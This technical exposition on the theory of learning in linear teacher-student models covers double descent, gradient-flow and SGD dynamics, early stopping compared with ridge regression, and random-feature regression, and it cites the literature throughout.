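Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved both formulas for inputs with independent entries and slightly more than four finite moments, whether or not they are Gaussian. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, treated the same limit with the cavity method and found very good agreement with simulations, even for systems of 10 to 1,000 samples and features. For Gaussian inputs, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the expected error exactly at finite size.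 Their result differs from the limiting formulas only in that the gap between n and d shrinks by one, so q = σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n is at least d + 2. With 100 parameters, 110 samples and σ² = 0.25, this gives 2.78, compared with 2.5 from the limiting formula.

### The error peak at one sample per parameter

The table gives the error for noise of variance 0.25. The last column shows the error of ridge regression with its best penalty, λ = σ².

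| α | Missing directions | Fitted noise | Excess error q | Mean squared weight | q with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 3.15 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.18 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 samples per parameter triples the error. The student learns about more directions, but the fitted noise grows ninefold. Zero weights would give q = 1, which is better than fitting for any α between 0.75 and 1.25. In general this range runs from 1 − σ² to 1 + σ², as Hastie and colleagues found. If σ is below 1, the error has a local minimum of 2σ − σ² at α = 1 − σ. The first row of the table shows this minimum, and the error does not fall back to that level until α = 1.33.

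Nakkiran simulated the effect with 1,000 parameters and σ = 0.1, averaging over 50 runs, and the results closely matched the formulas. The formulas give a local minimum of q = 0.19 at 900 samples. The error then rises to its peak at 1,000 samples and falls back to 0.19 at about 1,053 samples.

The peak arises because the last few directions are badly sampled. When n = d − 1, exactly one direction u is still free. The next sample has component z/√d along u, where z is a standard Gaussian. The student has to fit the whole residual r by moving along u, which adds r²/z² to the mean squared size of the weights. This term is very large when z is small, and the average of 1/z² is infinite, which is why Belkin and colleagues obtain an infinite expected error whenever n and d differ by at most one. The error on any single dataset is still finite, but it varies widely between datasets, so q is not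 self-averaging at that point.

With many more parameters than samples, the student can fit the same noise by changing its weights only a little. The table shows this in the mean squared weight, which is 1 for the teacher and rises above 3 for the student near the peak. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that, for any data matrix, adding a feature can never raise the smallest singular value while there are fewer features than samples, and can never lower it once there are at least as many.

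Researchers usually plot the error against the number of parameters with the dataset fixed. The error then peaks at d = n and falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. Belkin and colleagues proposed the name, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern back three decades, at least to work by Manfred Opper.

In the model here, adding parameters also makes the teacher more complicated, so the error is lowest when there are few parameters. Past the peak, q falls only as far as the local minimum and then rises towards 1. A student that uses only some of the teacher's features can behave differently. Belkin and colleagues give an example with 40 samples and 100 features, of which the student uses a random subset. The signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. By their formula, the generalisation error is 1.04 with no features, infinite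 with 39 to 41, and 0.67 with all 100, which is the lowest value on the curve. If the student instead adds the most useful features first, the best number of features is below 40. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

Authors split this error into bias and variance differently. Hastie and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and count the whole term 1 − α as bias. Nakkiran also averages over the inputs, which leaves a bias of (1 − α)² and moves α(1 − α) into the variance without changing the total. Rocks and Mehta attribute contradictory claims about how bias changes beyond the peak to such differences in definition.

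Near the peak, students trained on different data also end up with very different weights. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived the correlation between two linear students that learn from the same teacher on independent datasets. For α above 1, the correlation is 1/(1 + σ²/(α − 1)). In the example, it is 0.8 at α = 2, 0.29 at α = 1.1 and zero at α = 1. They found a similar dip in simulations of nonlinear networks.

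The peak occurs in the unpenalised fit and disappears with the best penalty, where the error falls steadily as data are added (last column of the table). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may be the reason.

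### How long gradient flow takes

Krogh and Hertz started with the case without noise. The teacher weights w* then fit the data exactly, so the flow equation for ridge regression holds with λ = 0 and w* in place of ŵ. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue μ, the error shrinks as e^(−μt), independently of all the other directions. The excess error is the mean square of these components. Starting from zero weights it is

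q(t) = ∫ρ(μ) e^(−2μt) dμ, plus 1 − α if α < 1,

where ρ is the Marchenko–Pastur density of the positive eigenvalues, given above for ridge regression, with edges μ± = (1 ± √α)².

Without a penalty, the weights converge most slowly along the direction with the smallest positive eigenvalue, μ₋, so their relaxation time is 1/μ₋ = 1/(√α − 1)². The squared error decays twice as fast. With step size η = 1/μ₊, half the largest stable value, one relaxation time takes μ₊/μ₋ steps of gradient descent.

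| α | Smallest positive eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Relaxation time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 12 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | 380 | 1,440 |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 4.20 | 420 | 1,760 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5.83 | 6 | 34 |

Near α = 1, the same small eigenvalues thus cause both the large error and the slow training. Physicists call the slow training critical slowing down, because many materials also relax more slowly as they approach a phase transition.

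At α = 1 the eigenvalues reach down to zero and there is no longest relaxation time. For small μ the density is close to 1/(π√μ), and the integral for long times becomes

q(t) ≈ (1/π) ∫ μ^(−1/2) e^(−2μt) dμ = 1/√(2πt).

This is the t^(−1/2) law of Krogh and Hertz. The student eventually learns the teacher perfectly, but reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as long. When α is close but not equal to 1, the decaying part of the error follows the same law until t reaches the relaxation time, then falls exponentially.

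Noise in the labels adds a term that grows during training. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived the full expression, which for a start from zero is

q(t) = average over the eigenvalues of e^(−2μt) + (σ²/μ)(1 − e^(−μt))².

The first term is what the student has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has fitted. Directions with small eigenvalues end up with the most noise but take the longest to acquire it. In simulations with 300 parameters at α = ½, 1 and 2, training and test error followed the theory closely throughout training. As t goes to infinity, the expression gives the two formulas for q at the start of this section.

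At α = 1, the density at small μ makes the noise term grow in proportion to √t. With σ² = 0.25, the excess error is about 1.6 at t = 100 and about 16 at t = 10,000. The growth stops only because d is finite. About 2d√μ/π eigenvalues lie below a small value μ, so the smallest is of order 1/d². After a time of order d², the student has fitted all the noise and the excess error is of order σ²d. Here the order of limits does matter, because if d goes to infinity first, gradient flow never gets close to the minimiser at any fixed time.

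This can't be seen in the training loss. *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models* (Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2020) studies how many steps gradient descent needs before the gradient falls below a chosen size. For large random problems, this number becomes the same for almost every dataset and doesn't depend on the distribution of the input entries. At n = d with noisy labels, the squared gradient after k steps falls as k^(−3/2), whatever the value of d. A practitioner who stops once the gradient is small will therefore see normal convergence while the weights move further and further from the teacher. Without noise, the squared gradient falls as k^(−5/2), and the test error also falls.

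### Which perfect fit gradient descent finds

Below α = 1 the relaxation time is finite again, but the end point is no longer unique. Every gradient is Xᵀ times a vector of residuals, which is a linear combination of the inputs, so gradient descent cannot move the weights in a direction orthogonal to all the inputs. Advani and Saxe call these directions, a fraction 1 − α of the total, the frozen subspace.

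If the initial weights are zero, their component in the frozen subspace stays zero. Any two perfect fits differ by a vector orthogonal to all the inputs, so exactly one perfect fit has no frozen component, and by Pythagoras' theorem it has the smallest norm. Gradient descent from zero therefore converges to this minimum-norm solution, as Hastie and colleagues prove for any step size up to 1/μ₊. From any other start, it converges to the perfect fit closest to the initial weights, by the same argument.

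If the initial weights are random, with mean zero and variance w₀², the difference between student and teacher has mean square 1 + w₀² in each frozen direction, and training doesn't change it. Without noise, the student converges to the teacher in all the other directions. This is why Krogh and Hertz found a final error of (1 + w₀²)(1 − α) from a random start and 1 − α from a zero start. Label noise adds the same σ²α/(1 − α) in both cases. At α = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, starting with w₀² = 1 instead of zero weights raises the final error from 0.75 to 1.25. At α = 0.9, it raises the error only from 2.35 to 2.45. For α above 1, the start has no lasting effect.

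Gradient descent also cannot correct noise in the weight updates along the frozen directions. Krogh and Hertz added random noise of strength T to the weights throughout training. When α is above 1, gradient descent pulls the weights back, and the noise adds a constant T/(α − 1) to the error. When α is below 1, nothing pulls the weights back along the frozen directions, so the weights there follow a random walk and the error grows as 2T(1 − α)t.

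A small penalty would erase the influence of the initial weights, but only after a training time of order 1/λ. Training to convergence and then letting λ go to 0 therefore gives the minimum-norm solution from any initial weights, whereas setting λ = 0 before training preserves the part of the initial weights that gradient descent cannot change. The zero-penalty limit of the replica formula corresponds to the first case, so it predicts the outcome of unpenalised gradient descent only when the initial weights are zero or close to it.

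A random start can be useful for sampling from the posterior distribution over teachers. If the labels have no noise and the teacher and initial weights are both Gaussian with variance 1, the final weights are a random draw from this posterior. The minimum-norm solution is the posterior mean, and a single draw has twice its error, in agreement with the formula at w₀² = 1. Averaging the final weights over many random starts recovers the minimum-norm solution. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the general method, "sample-then-optimise", which also covers noisy labels.

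Other perfect fits can have very different errors. They all satisfy X(w − w*) = ε, where ε is the list of noise values. The shortest such w − w* gives the lowest possible error, q = σ²α/(1 − α), and there is no upper limit. At α = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, this minimum is 0.25, while the minimum-norm solution has an error of 0.75. Reaching 0.25 would require knowing the teacher's component in the frozen directions, but weaker prior knowledge can also help. For example, if most teacher weights are zero, it makes sense to choose the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators* (2021) shows that the error of this fit often has more than two descents as the number of parameters grows.

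Gradient descent on w itself, started from zero, does not find that sparse solution, though other parametrisations of the same linear model favour such fits. When several weight vectors share the smallest training loss, a prediction for "the optimum" must therefore specify which one it describes, and a comparison with gradient descent must also specify the starting point.

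## Early stopping and stochastic gradient descent

Without a penalty, gradient flow fits the noisiest directions last, so stopping early can give better weights than training to the end. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) traces early stopping to work on neural networks in the late 1980s and on ill-posed linear problems in the 1970s. It also compares early stopping with ridge regression, whose best error the replica method predicts exactly. A well-timed stop nearly matches that error in the standard model, and it can do much better than ridge when the teacher favours some directions over others.

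### Two ways to shrink a direction

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along each eigenvector of XᵀX by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the eigenvalue. Gradient flow started from zero and stopped at time t multiplies it by 1 − e^(−μt). Both factors are near 0 when μ is small and near 1 when μ is large.

No single choice of t makes the factors equal for every μ, but t = 1/λ makes them agree when μ is small. For larger μ, gradient flow shrinks less than ridge. At μ = λ, ridge keeps 50% of the least-squares weight and gradient flow keeps 63%. At μ = 10λ, they keep 91% and 99.995%.

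As Ali and colleagues show, the stopped weights are also the exact minimiser of a penalised loss in which the penalty depends on the direction:

λ(μ) = μ/(e^(μt) − 1).

This penalty is close to 1/t where μ is small, but at μ = 10/t it is about 2,200 times smaller than 1/t. Early stopping is therefore a form of ridge regression that hardly penalises the directions with the most data.

### How close early stopping comes to ridge

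With t = 1/λ, the excess error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. Ali and colleagues prove this for every t, every data matrix and every teacher, and the proof takes a few lines. Write x = μt and compare the two methods one direction at a time. The fraction of the teacher's weight still to be learned is e^(−x) for gradient flow and 1/(1 + x) for ridge, and

e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x),

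so gradient flow never has the larger error from shrinkage. It does fit more noise, but only up to a limit:

1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 x/(1 + x).

The error from fitted noise depends on the square of this factor, and 1.2985² is about 1.69. Adding up the directions gives the bound.

The bound tightens to between 1 and 1.22 if each method uses its own best setting and the teacher weights have the same variance in every direction. The ratio of the errors cannot be below 1 for a Gaussian teacher and noise, because ridge with the best penalty, λ* = σ², is then Bayes-optimal. This lower limit also holds for other distributions, because both errors depend only on variances. The upper limit comes from stopping at t = 1/λ*, which need not be the best time.

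Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, improved the upper limit by allowing any stopping time t = τ/λ*. With x now standing for μ/λ*, the ratio of the two errors in one direction is

(1 + x)e^(−2τx) + (1 + x)(1 − e^(−τx))²/x.

They took the largest value over all x, since the eigenvalues could lie anywhere, and then chose τ to minimise that value. The result is 1.0786, at τ ≈ 0.46. Stopping at a little under half of 1/λ* therefore raises the excess error by at most about 8%.

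We can work out the earlier example, which has two samples per parameter and σ² = 0.25, by integrating the formula for q(t) over the Marchenko–Pastur density.

| Time t | Excess error, gradient flow | Penalty λ = 1/t | Excess error, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.5 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 0.231 | 0.125 | 0.186 |
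| ∞ | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Gradient flow reaches its lowest excess error, 0.182, near t = 2. This is 4% higher than the 0.175 achieved with the best ridge penalty, though the gap in generalisation error, which includes the noise, is under 2%. Gradient descent with step size 1/μ₊ reaches t = 2 in about 12 steps. Stopping at t = 1/λ* = 4 instead would raise the excess error by a tenth.

Early stopping helps most at one sample per parameter, where the error of the unpenalised fit has no upper limit. With the same noise, stopping near t = 2.5 gives q = 0.400, compared with 0.390 for the best ridge penalty.

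In Ali and colleagues' simulations, the gap was smaller still. With 500 samples, 1,000 parameters and noise as strong as the signal, gradient flow's lowest error was 0.4% above ridge's. When they matched the two methods by the length of the weight vector instead of by t = 1/λ, the errors differed by at most 0.5% along the whole path. They had no theory to explain such close agreement.

Faster algorithms are harder to stop at the right time. Nesterov's method adds momentum to each step, and Sheng and Ali show that its error at the best stopping time is at most 1.6 times that of tuned ridge. The stopping time that matches a ridge penalty λ grows as 1/√λ, compared with 1/λ for gradient descent, so Nesterov's method can need less time when the best penalty is small. However, its error oscillates and the fitted noise can grow quickly, and Sheng and Ali show that no such bound holds along the whole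 path.

For losses other than the square loss, the known link is looser. In *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove a result for any convex loss f of bounded curvature. After T steps of size η from zero, and with λ = 1/(ηT), the value of f(w) + ¼λ|w|² at the final iterate lies between the minimum of that expression over all w and the minimum of f(w) + λ|w|². The resulting bound on the test error is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, so it is useful when samples far outnumber parameters but does not shrink in the proportional limit.

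### The best time to stop

Early stopping falls short of ridge because one stopping time has to serve every direction. Advani and Saxe calculated the time that would be best for a single direction. With zero initial weights it is

t = (1/μ) log(1 + μ/σ²).

Putting this time into the shrinkage factor 1 − e^(−μt) gives μ/(μ + σ²), the factor for the best ridge penalty. If we could stop each direction at its own best time, gradient flow would produce the optimal ridge solution. In the example, the best times run from 0.5 for the largest eigenvalue to 3.0 for the smallest, so using t = 2 for all directions is a compromise.

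The formula also shows that the best training time is longer for cleaner data, though it grows only logarithmically as the noise falls. With weak noise, the best time is longest near α = 1, because the data are then good enough to make learning worthwhile even in directions with small eigenvalues. Advani and Saxe compared early stopping with the best ridge penalty over a range of α at σ² = 0.2, and found that the generalisation error of early stopping was never more than 3% higher.

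This holds only for small initial weights, because a random start has the same effect as a teacher with larger weights. In the example, with initial weights of variance 1, even a separate stopping time for each direction would give q = 0.204, compared with 0.175 from a zero start. With fewer samples than parameters, the weights also keep their random initial values in the directions that training cannot change, which adds to the error.

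Advani and Saxe also trained nonlinear students on 300 noisy examples from a teacher with 30 hidden units, adjusting only the output weights. With early stopping, the largest student did best, although its 16,326 hidden units outnumbered the examples 54 to 1. With much longer training, the best student had about 60 hidden units.

### When early stopping beats ridge

In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove that for any ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has at most a constant times the error of ridge. The constant depends on the input distribution and on a bound on the signal-to-noise ratio, but not on the dimension or on the direction of the teacher. They also prove that in some problems the error of gradient descent falls as a faster power of n than that of ridge with its best penalty. This seems to contradict the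 lower limit of 1 on the ratio, which seems to imply that early stopping can never beat a tuned ridge penalty.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the teacher. The lower limit of 1 requires teacher weights with equal variance in every direction. Ridge regression penalises all directions equally, which suits such a teacher but not others. If the teacher's weights lie mostly in directions where the inputs vary a lot, a good method should shrink the weights in those directions very little, as early stopping does. In the standard model the inputs vary equally in all directions, so the teacher's orientation makes no difference and ridge keeps its small advantage.

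Wu and colleagues derive the rates for inputs whose variances along successive directions fall as i^(−a), with a > 1. A second exponent, r, measures how strongly the teacher concentrates on the high-variance directions. With a well-chosen stopping time, the error of gradient descent falls as n^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar)), which is the best possible rate for every r. Ridge achieves the same rate up to r = 1, but its rate does not improve for larger r, because its error in a strong direction shrinks only in proportion to λ/μ. To learn those directions accurately it needs a small λ, which also makes it fit more noise in the weak directions. Gradient descent learns the strong directions exponentially fast and can stop before it fits much of that noise.

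For a = 2 and r = 2, the error falls as n^(−8/9) for gradient descent and n^(−4/5) for ridge. If the constants were equal, gradient descent would have about a third of the error of ridge at a million samples. The two exponents always differ by less than 1/3 in this family of problems.

For correlated inputs, Ali and colleagues could bound the prediction error only on average over teachers with no preferred direction, where the matrices in the proof commute. Wu and colleagues removed that restriction but needed stronger assumptions about the inputs, and their constant may exceed 1.69.

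### Test error that falls twice

Early stopping is easy to apply if the test error falls to a minimum and then rises, but the error may fall again later. In the linear model, each direction has its own error curve, which falls while the student learns the teacher's weight and then rises, or at least levels off, as the student fits noise. The sum of these curves usually has one minimum when the eigenvalues are close together. If the eigenvalues form two widely separated groups, the student can overfit in the directions with large eigenvalues before it has begun to learn in those with small ones.

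*Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) presents a teacher-student model in which the student sees two groups of features on different scales and learns each at a speed proportional to the square of its scale. With a scale ratio of 100 and little or no penalty, the test error falls, rises and falls again during training. A moderate penalty stops the student from learning the slow features, which removes the second fall and leaves the usual single minimum. A ratio of 100,000 also leaves a single minimum, because the slow features then take too long to affect the error.

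Their prediction comes from a replica calculation, which normally describes only the end of training. To include training time, they wrote the weights after t steps of size η as the minimum of a modified loss, and approximated that loss by the original loss plus an extra ridge penalty of 1/(ηt). This is the match between time and penalty discussed above, and it makes their closed formulas approximate even for infinite d. Numerical simulations supported the formulas.

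They also trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. Its error varied with training time and penalty in a broadly similar way. The resemblance is only qualitative, but it suggests that stopping at the first rise in test error may miss a later improvement.

### What random sampling adds

For least squares, one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a single random sample is

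w ← w + γx(y − x·w).

Here γ is the step size, and n steps count as one pass over the data. On average, each update is 1/n of a full gradient step, so k steps of SGD correspond to a gradient-flow time of t = γk/n. Individual updates vary around that average.

Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, describe the scatter with a stochastic differential equation. In the time units used here and without a penalty, it reads

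dw = −∇L dt + √(γ T XᵀX) dB,

where B is Brownian motion and T is the current training error, the mean squared residual. They prove that in high dimension this equation gives the same training and test error as SGD over any fixed number of passes. Earlier approximations of this type needed very small steps, but this one does not.

The noise is proportional to the training error. Once it has entered the weights, the gradient pulls it back out at the usual rate for each direction. This leads to two equations for the errors:

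T(t) = T₀(t) + (γ/α) ∫ h₂(t − s) T(s) ds,

q(t) = q₀(t) + γ ∫ h₁(t − s) T(s) ds.

Here T₀ and q₀ are the errors of gradient flow, hₖ(u) is the average of μᵏe^(−2μu) over the eigenvalues μ, and the integrals run from 0 to t. The first equation has T on both sides because noise raises the training error and a higher training error produces more noise. It is easy to solve numerically, and its solution then gives q.

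Over long times the integrals reduce to simple factors. For a constant step size γ below 2, the training error settles at 1/(1 − γ/2) times its minimum. Least squares with α above 1 has a minimum training error of σ²(1 − 1/α), so the excess error settles at

q = σ²/(α − 1) + γσ²(1 − 1/α)/(2 − γ).

The second term is the lasting error from random sampling. In the example with α = 2 and σ² = 0.25, a step size of 0.1 raises the final excess error from 0.250 to 0.257, and a step size of 1 raises it to 0.375. With fewer samples than parameters and no penalty, random sampling adds no lasting error, because the student can fit the data perfectly. The noise vanishes along with the training error, and SGD started from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution even with a constant step size. A ridge penalty keeps the training error above zero, so with a constant step size the noise persists for every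 α.

Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, prove that SGD's extra error disappears if the step size falls to zero slowly enough that the sum of the step sizes still diverges. They also prove that SGD noise never lowers the expected test error in this problem. The gradient is linear in the weights, so the average of many noisy runs follows gradient flow exactly, and because the error measure is convex, scatter around that average cannot lower the expected error. This contradicts the common explanation that SGD generalises well because of its noise, though only for the square loss with a linear model. They leave open whether the noise helps in non-convex problems.

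SGD does have an advantage in speed. The largest stable step of full gradient descent depends on the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, while the limit for SGD depends on the average eigenvalue. At α = 2, with each method at half its largest stable step, one pass of SGD advances the gradient-flow time by 1, while a full gradient step uses the same number of samples and advances it by 0.17. The comparison depends on the data, and Paquette and colleagues point out settings in which full gradient descent with momentum is more efficient than SGD.

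A newer derivation reaches the same pair of equations through dynamical mean-field theory, which describes one typical weight and one typical prediction. In *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) study a continuous-time approximation of small-batch SGD for a class of models that includes two-layer networks. They prove that their equations describe this approximation in the proportional limit. The proof covers any fixed training time for linear regression, but only a limited initial period for nonlinear models. They cite concurrent work by Fan and Wang showing that the approximation does not match SGD exactly in high dimension. Still, in Nishiyama and Imaizumi's simulations of logistic regression with 2,048 samples and 1,024 parameters, the predicted errors agreed well with those of SGD.

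### A single pass over the data

If SGD uses each sample only once, every input is independent of the current weights and the analysis becomes much simpler. One step changes the error vector e = w − w* by −γx(x·e − ε), where ε is the noise in the label. Since |x|² is about 1, the expected change in |e|² is −2γq + γ²(q + σ²). Each sample adds 1/d to α, so

dq/dα = −2γq + γ²(q + σ²).

The first term is what the student learns from a sample, and the second is the random error the sample adds. The best step size is γ = q/(q + σ²), which starts at 0.8 in the example and falls as the student improves. With this step size, the excess error after two samples per parameter is 0.268, compared with 0.250 for full least squares and 0.182 for gradient flow with early stopping. The difference between one pass and repeated passes is larger without label noise, when one pass leaves an error of at least e^(−α),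 or 0.135 at α = 2, and repeated passes recover the teacher exactly.

Repeated passes are not always better, though. *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (2023) compares one pass with many in simulations with 2,000 parameters. It reports that many passes did much better on small datasets but always slightly worse on large ones. The formulas above suggest a reason. With α = 10, σ² = 0.25 and a constant step size of 0.5, one pass ends at q = 0.084 and many passes settle at 0.103. The scatter of the updates worsens both results, but a student that reuses samples also fits their noise.

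For inputs with unequal variances, Wu and colleagues show that neither full gradient descent nor one-pass SGD is better in every problem. In one of their examples, the error of full gradient descent falls more slowly with n than that of one-pass SGD, even with the best stopping time. The teacher depends on one input direction, which has variance n^(−0.9), and at least n² − 1 other directions each have a tiny variance. These weak directions together make up most of each input's length, and different samples are nearly orthogonal in them. Full gradient descent can therefore fit each label partly through that sample's weak directions, which reduces the residuals before the student has learned the teacher's direction. However long training lasts, a fraction of about 1/(1 + n^0.1) of the signal remains unlearned, so the error is at least of order n^(−0.2). One-pass SGD computes each update from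 the residual on a new sample, which memorising earlier samples does not reduce, and its error falls as (log n)/n.

This holds even without label noise, so a single pass can beat an exact least-squares fit. However, the comparison is about rates for very large n. At a million samples, n^0.1 is only about 4, and the constants in the bounds still matter. The example also needs far more parameters than the proportional limit allows. Wu and colleagues prove that if the input variances decay quickly and without large gaps, as in a power law with exponent above 1, the error of well-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant times that of one-pass SGD, and in some cases it falls at a faster rate.

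## Random features and real data

Most of the formulas so far assume that the entries of an input are independent and have equal variance. Image pixels do not satisfy this assumption, and people often transform inputs before fitting a linear model to them. The ridge predictions still hold in many such cases, because the squared error usually depends on the inputs only through their covariances.

### The ridge equations with a covariance

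Suppose the inputs have covariance Ω/d instead of I/d. Along an eigenvector of Ω with eigenvalue ω, the inputs have variance ω/d. We now write w* for the teacher's weight in that direction. A squared error in this weight contributes to the prediction error in proportion to ω, so the excess error q becomes the average of ω(ŵ − w*)² over the d directions.

The cavity argument needs only small changes. Fitting a sample still divides its residual by 1 + g, but the response g now weights each direction by ω. The data pull a weight towards its true value with strength αω/(1 + g), and the variance of the random force also gains a factor ω. The two equations become

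g = average of ω/(λ + αω/(1 + g)),

q = average of ω[λ²w*² + αω(q + σ²)/(1 + g)²]/(λ + αω/(1 + g))².

These equations reduce to the earlier ridge equations when every ω equals 1. Otherwise the error depends on the teacher's orientation, because ridge regression estimates the teacher's components more accurately along directions with large ω.

Loureiro and colleagues also let the teacher and the student use different features of the same data. If the two sets of features are jointly Gaussian, the label splits into the best linear prediction from the student's features and a remainder that is independent of those features. The remainder acts as extra label noise, so the equations above still hold if w* denotes the weights of the best linear prediction and σ² includes the remainder's variance.

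### A fixed non-linear layer

In random-feature regression, a raw input z with D entries first passes through a fixed layer of d random units. Unit i computes

xᵢ = φ(fᵢ·z)/√d,

where fᵢ is a random unit vector and φ is a non-linear function such as the ReLU, max(0, u). Training changes only the d weights that combine these features. The student is a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, so its output is non-linear in z but still linear in the weights, and the training loss stays quadratic.

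The features are not Gaussian, since all d of them are functions of the same D numbers. The Gaussian equivalence principle holds that, when n, d and D grow in proportion, the training and test errors stay the same if Gaussian vectors with the same means and covariances replace the features. To see why, take z Gaussian and split the non-linear function into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

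φ(u) = κ₀ + κ₁u + κ⋆r(u),

where r(u) has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with u. Two random unit vectors have an overlap of about 1/√D. The linear parts of two features have a correlation of this size, and over many features these small correlations add up. The remainders have correlations of order 1/D at most, which are too small to matter apart from a shift common to all features. Each remainder therefore behaves like independent noise, and the features have covariance

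Ω = κ₁²FFᵀ + κ⋆²I,

where F is the matrix with rows fᵢ. For the ReLU, κ₁ is 0.5 and κ⋆ is about 0.30.

By the same argument, random features in this regime can learn only the linear part of the teacher, however many features are used, and the rest of the teacher's signal acts as noise.

If there are far more features than samples, the model reduces to ridge regression on the raw inputs. The fit depends on the features only through the inner products x·x′ between samples, which together form the kernel. For two different samples this product approaches κ₁²z·z′/D, up to a constant, and for a sample with itself there is an additional κ⋆². A ridge penalty adds a constant in exactly the same place, so the effective penalty on the raw inputs is

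(λ + κ⋆²)/κ₁².

For ReLU features with λ = 0, this is 0.36. The table shows the excess error (generalisation error minus σ²) for ReLU features as λ goes to 0, with a linear teacher, two samples per raw input dimension and σ² = 0.25. The values come from solving the equations above with the covariance Ω.

| Features per sample, d/n | Excess error |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 1 | infinite |
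| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| infinite | 0.18 |

With a fixed teacher, the generalisation error shows double descent, and the largest model has the lowest error. It fits every noisy label exactly, yet its error is only 3% above the 0.175 that ridge regression with the best penalty achieves on the raw inputs. Least squares on the raw inputs gives 0.25.

### The replica formula for other losses

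Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, gave the first replica formula for this model that covers general convex losses. In their calculation, the average over the data depends on the features only through the products x·w, one for each copy of the weights. Each product is a sum over many features, so it is close to Gaussian, and the average then depends only on the products' covariances. They presented the formula as a conjecture and tested it on logistic regression with 200 raw inputs and 600 samples. Simulations with the original features and with their Gaussian replacements both closely matched the predicted curves.

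For ridge regression with Gaussian random first-layer weights, the formula matches a result that Song Mei and Andrea Montanari had already proved in 2019. Mathematicians have since proved Gaussian equivalence for random features in the proportional regime under a broad class of other losses, as Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*.

### Tests on real images

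Loureiro and colleagues tested the ridge equations on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), each with 70,000 images of 784 pixels. Real labels come without a teacher, but the equations depend on the teacher only through the mean squared label and the average product of the label with each feature. These values are the same for every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels, so Loureiro and colleagues could calculate them from the data without choosing a teacher. They estimated Ω from all 70,000 images and then fitted ridge regression to random subsamples.

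The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with a penalty of 0.01. The features compared were the raw pixels, 1,953 random features, the same number of features from the scattering transform (a fixed set of wavelet filters), and the kernel that random features approach at infinite width. The Fashion-MNIST task was to tell clothing worn above the waist from clothing worn below it, using the 2,352 outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer, recorded before training and after 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data.

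The measured errors, averaged over ten subsamples, agreed closely with the predictions, including the position of the error peak. This is good evidence for the Gaussian equivalence, but the predictions used covariances from the full dataset, not just the training data. The agreement also fails when the subsample is nearly as large as the full dataset. In a test on the digits 8 and 9 with 7,000 images in total, the predicted error fell to zero because a linear teacher can reproduce all the labels, but the measured error levelled off.

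With the same ridge weights, theory and experiment agreed on the squared error but not on the number of misclassified digits. The squared error depends only on means and covariances, while the misclassification rate depends on the whole distribution of the student's outputs. Logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR10 photographs also departed from the theory, but the theory worked well for similar-looking images that a neural network had generated from Gaussian noise.

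### Test error over time and size

The ridge regression experiments used the explicit formula for the minimiser. Gradient descent also reaches it, since the loss is quadratic, but the test error along the path is harder to calculate than before. The weights still converge at a separate rate along each eigenvector of XᵀX. But the test error depends on the weight errors through Ω, which has different eigenvectors, so it includes cross terms between directions with different rates.

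Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, solved this problem for random features. They wrote the test error as integrals over one or two decay rates and reduced the necessary random-matrix averages to a system of algebraic equations. Their formulas give the test error at any time, for any ratio of features, samples and raw inputs. They assumed without proof that the matrix averages concentrate, that the Gaussian equivalence applies, and that the long-time and large-size limits can be exchanged. Their simulations agreed with the formulas.

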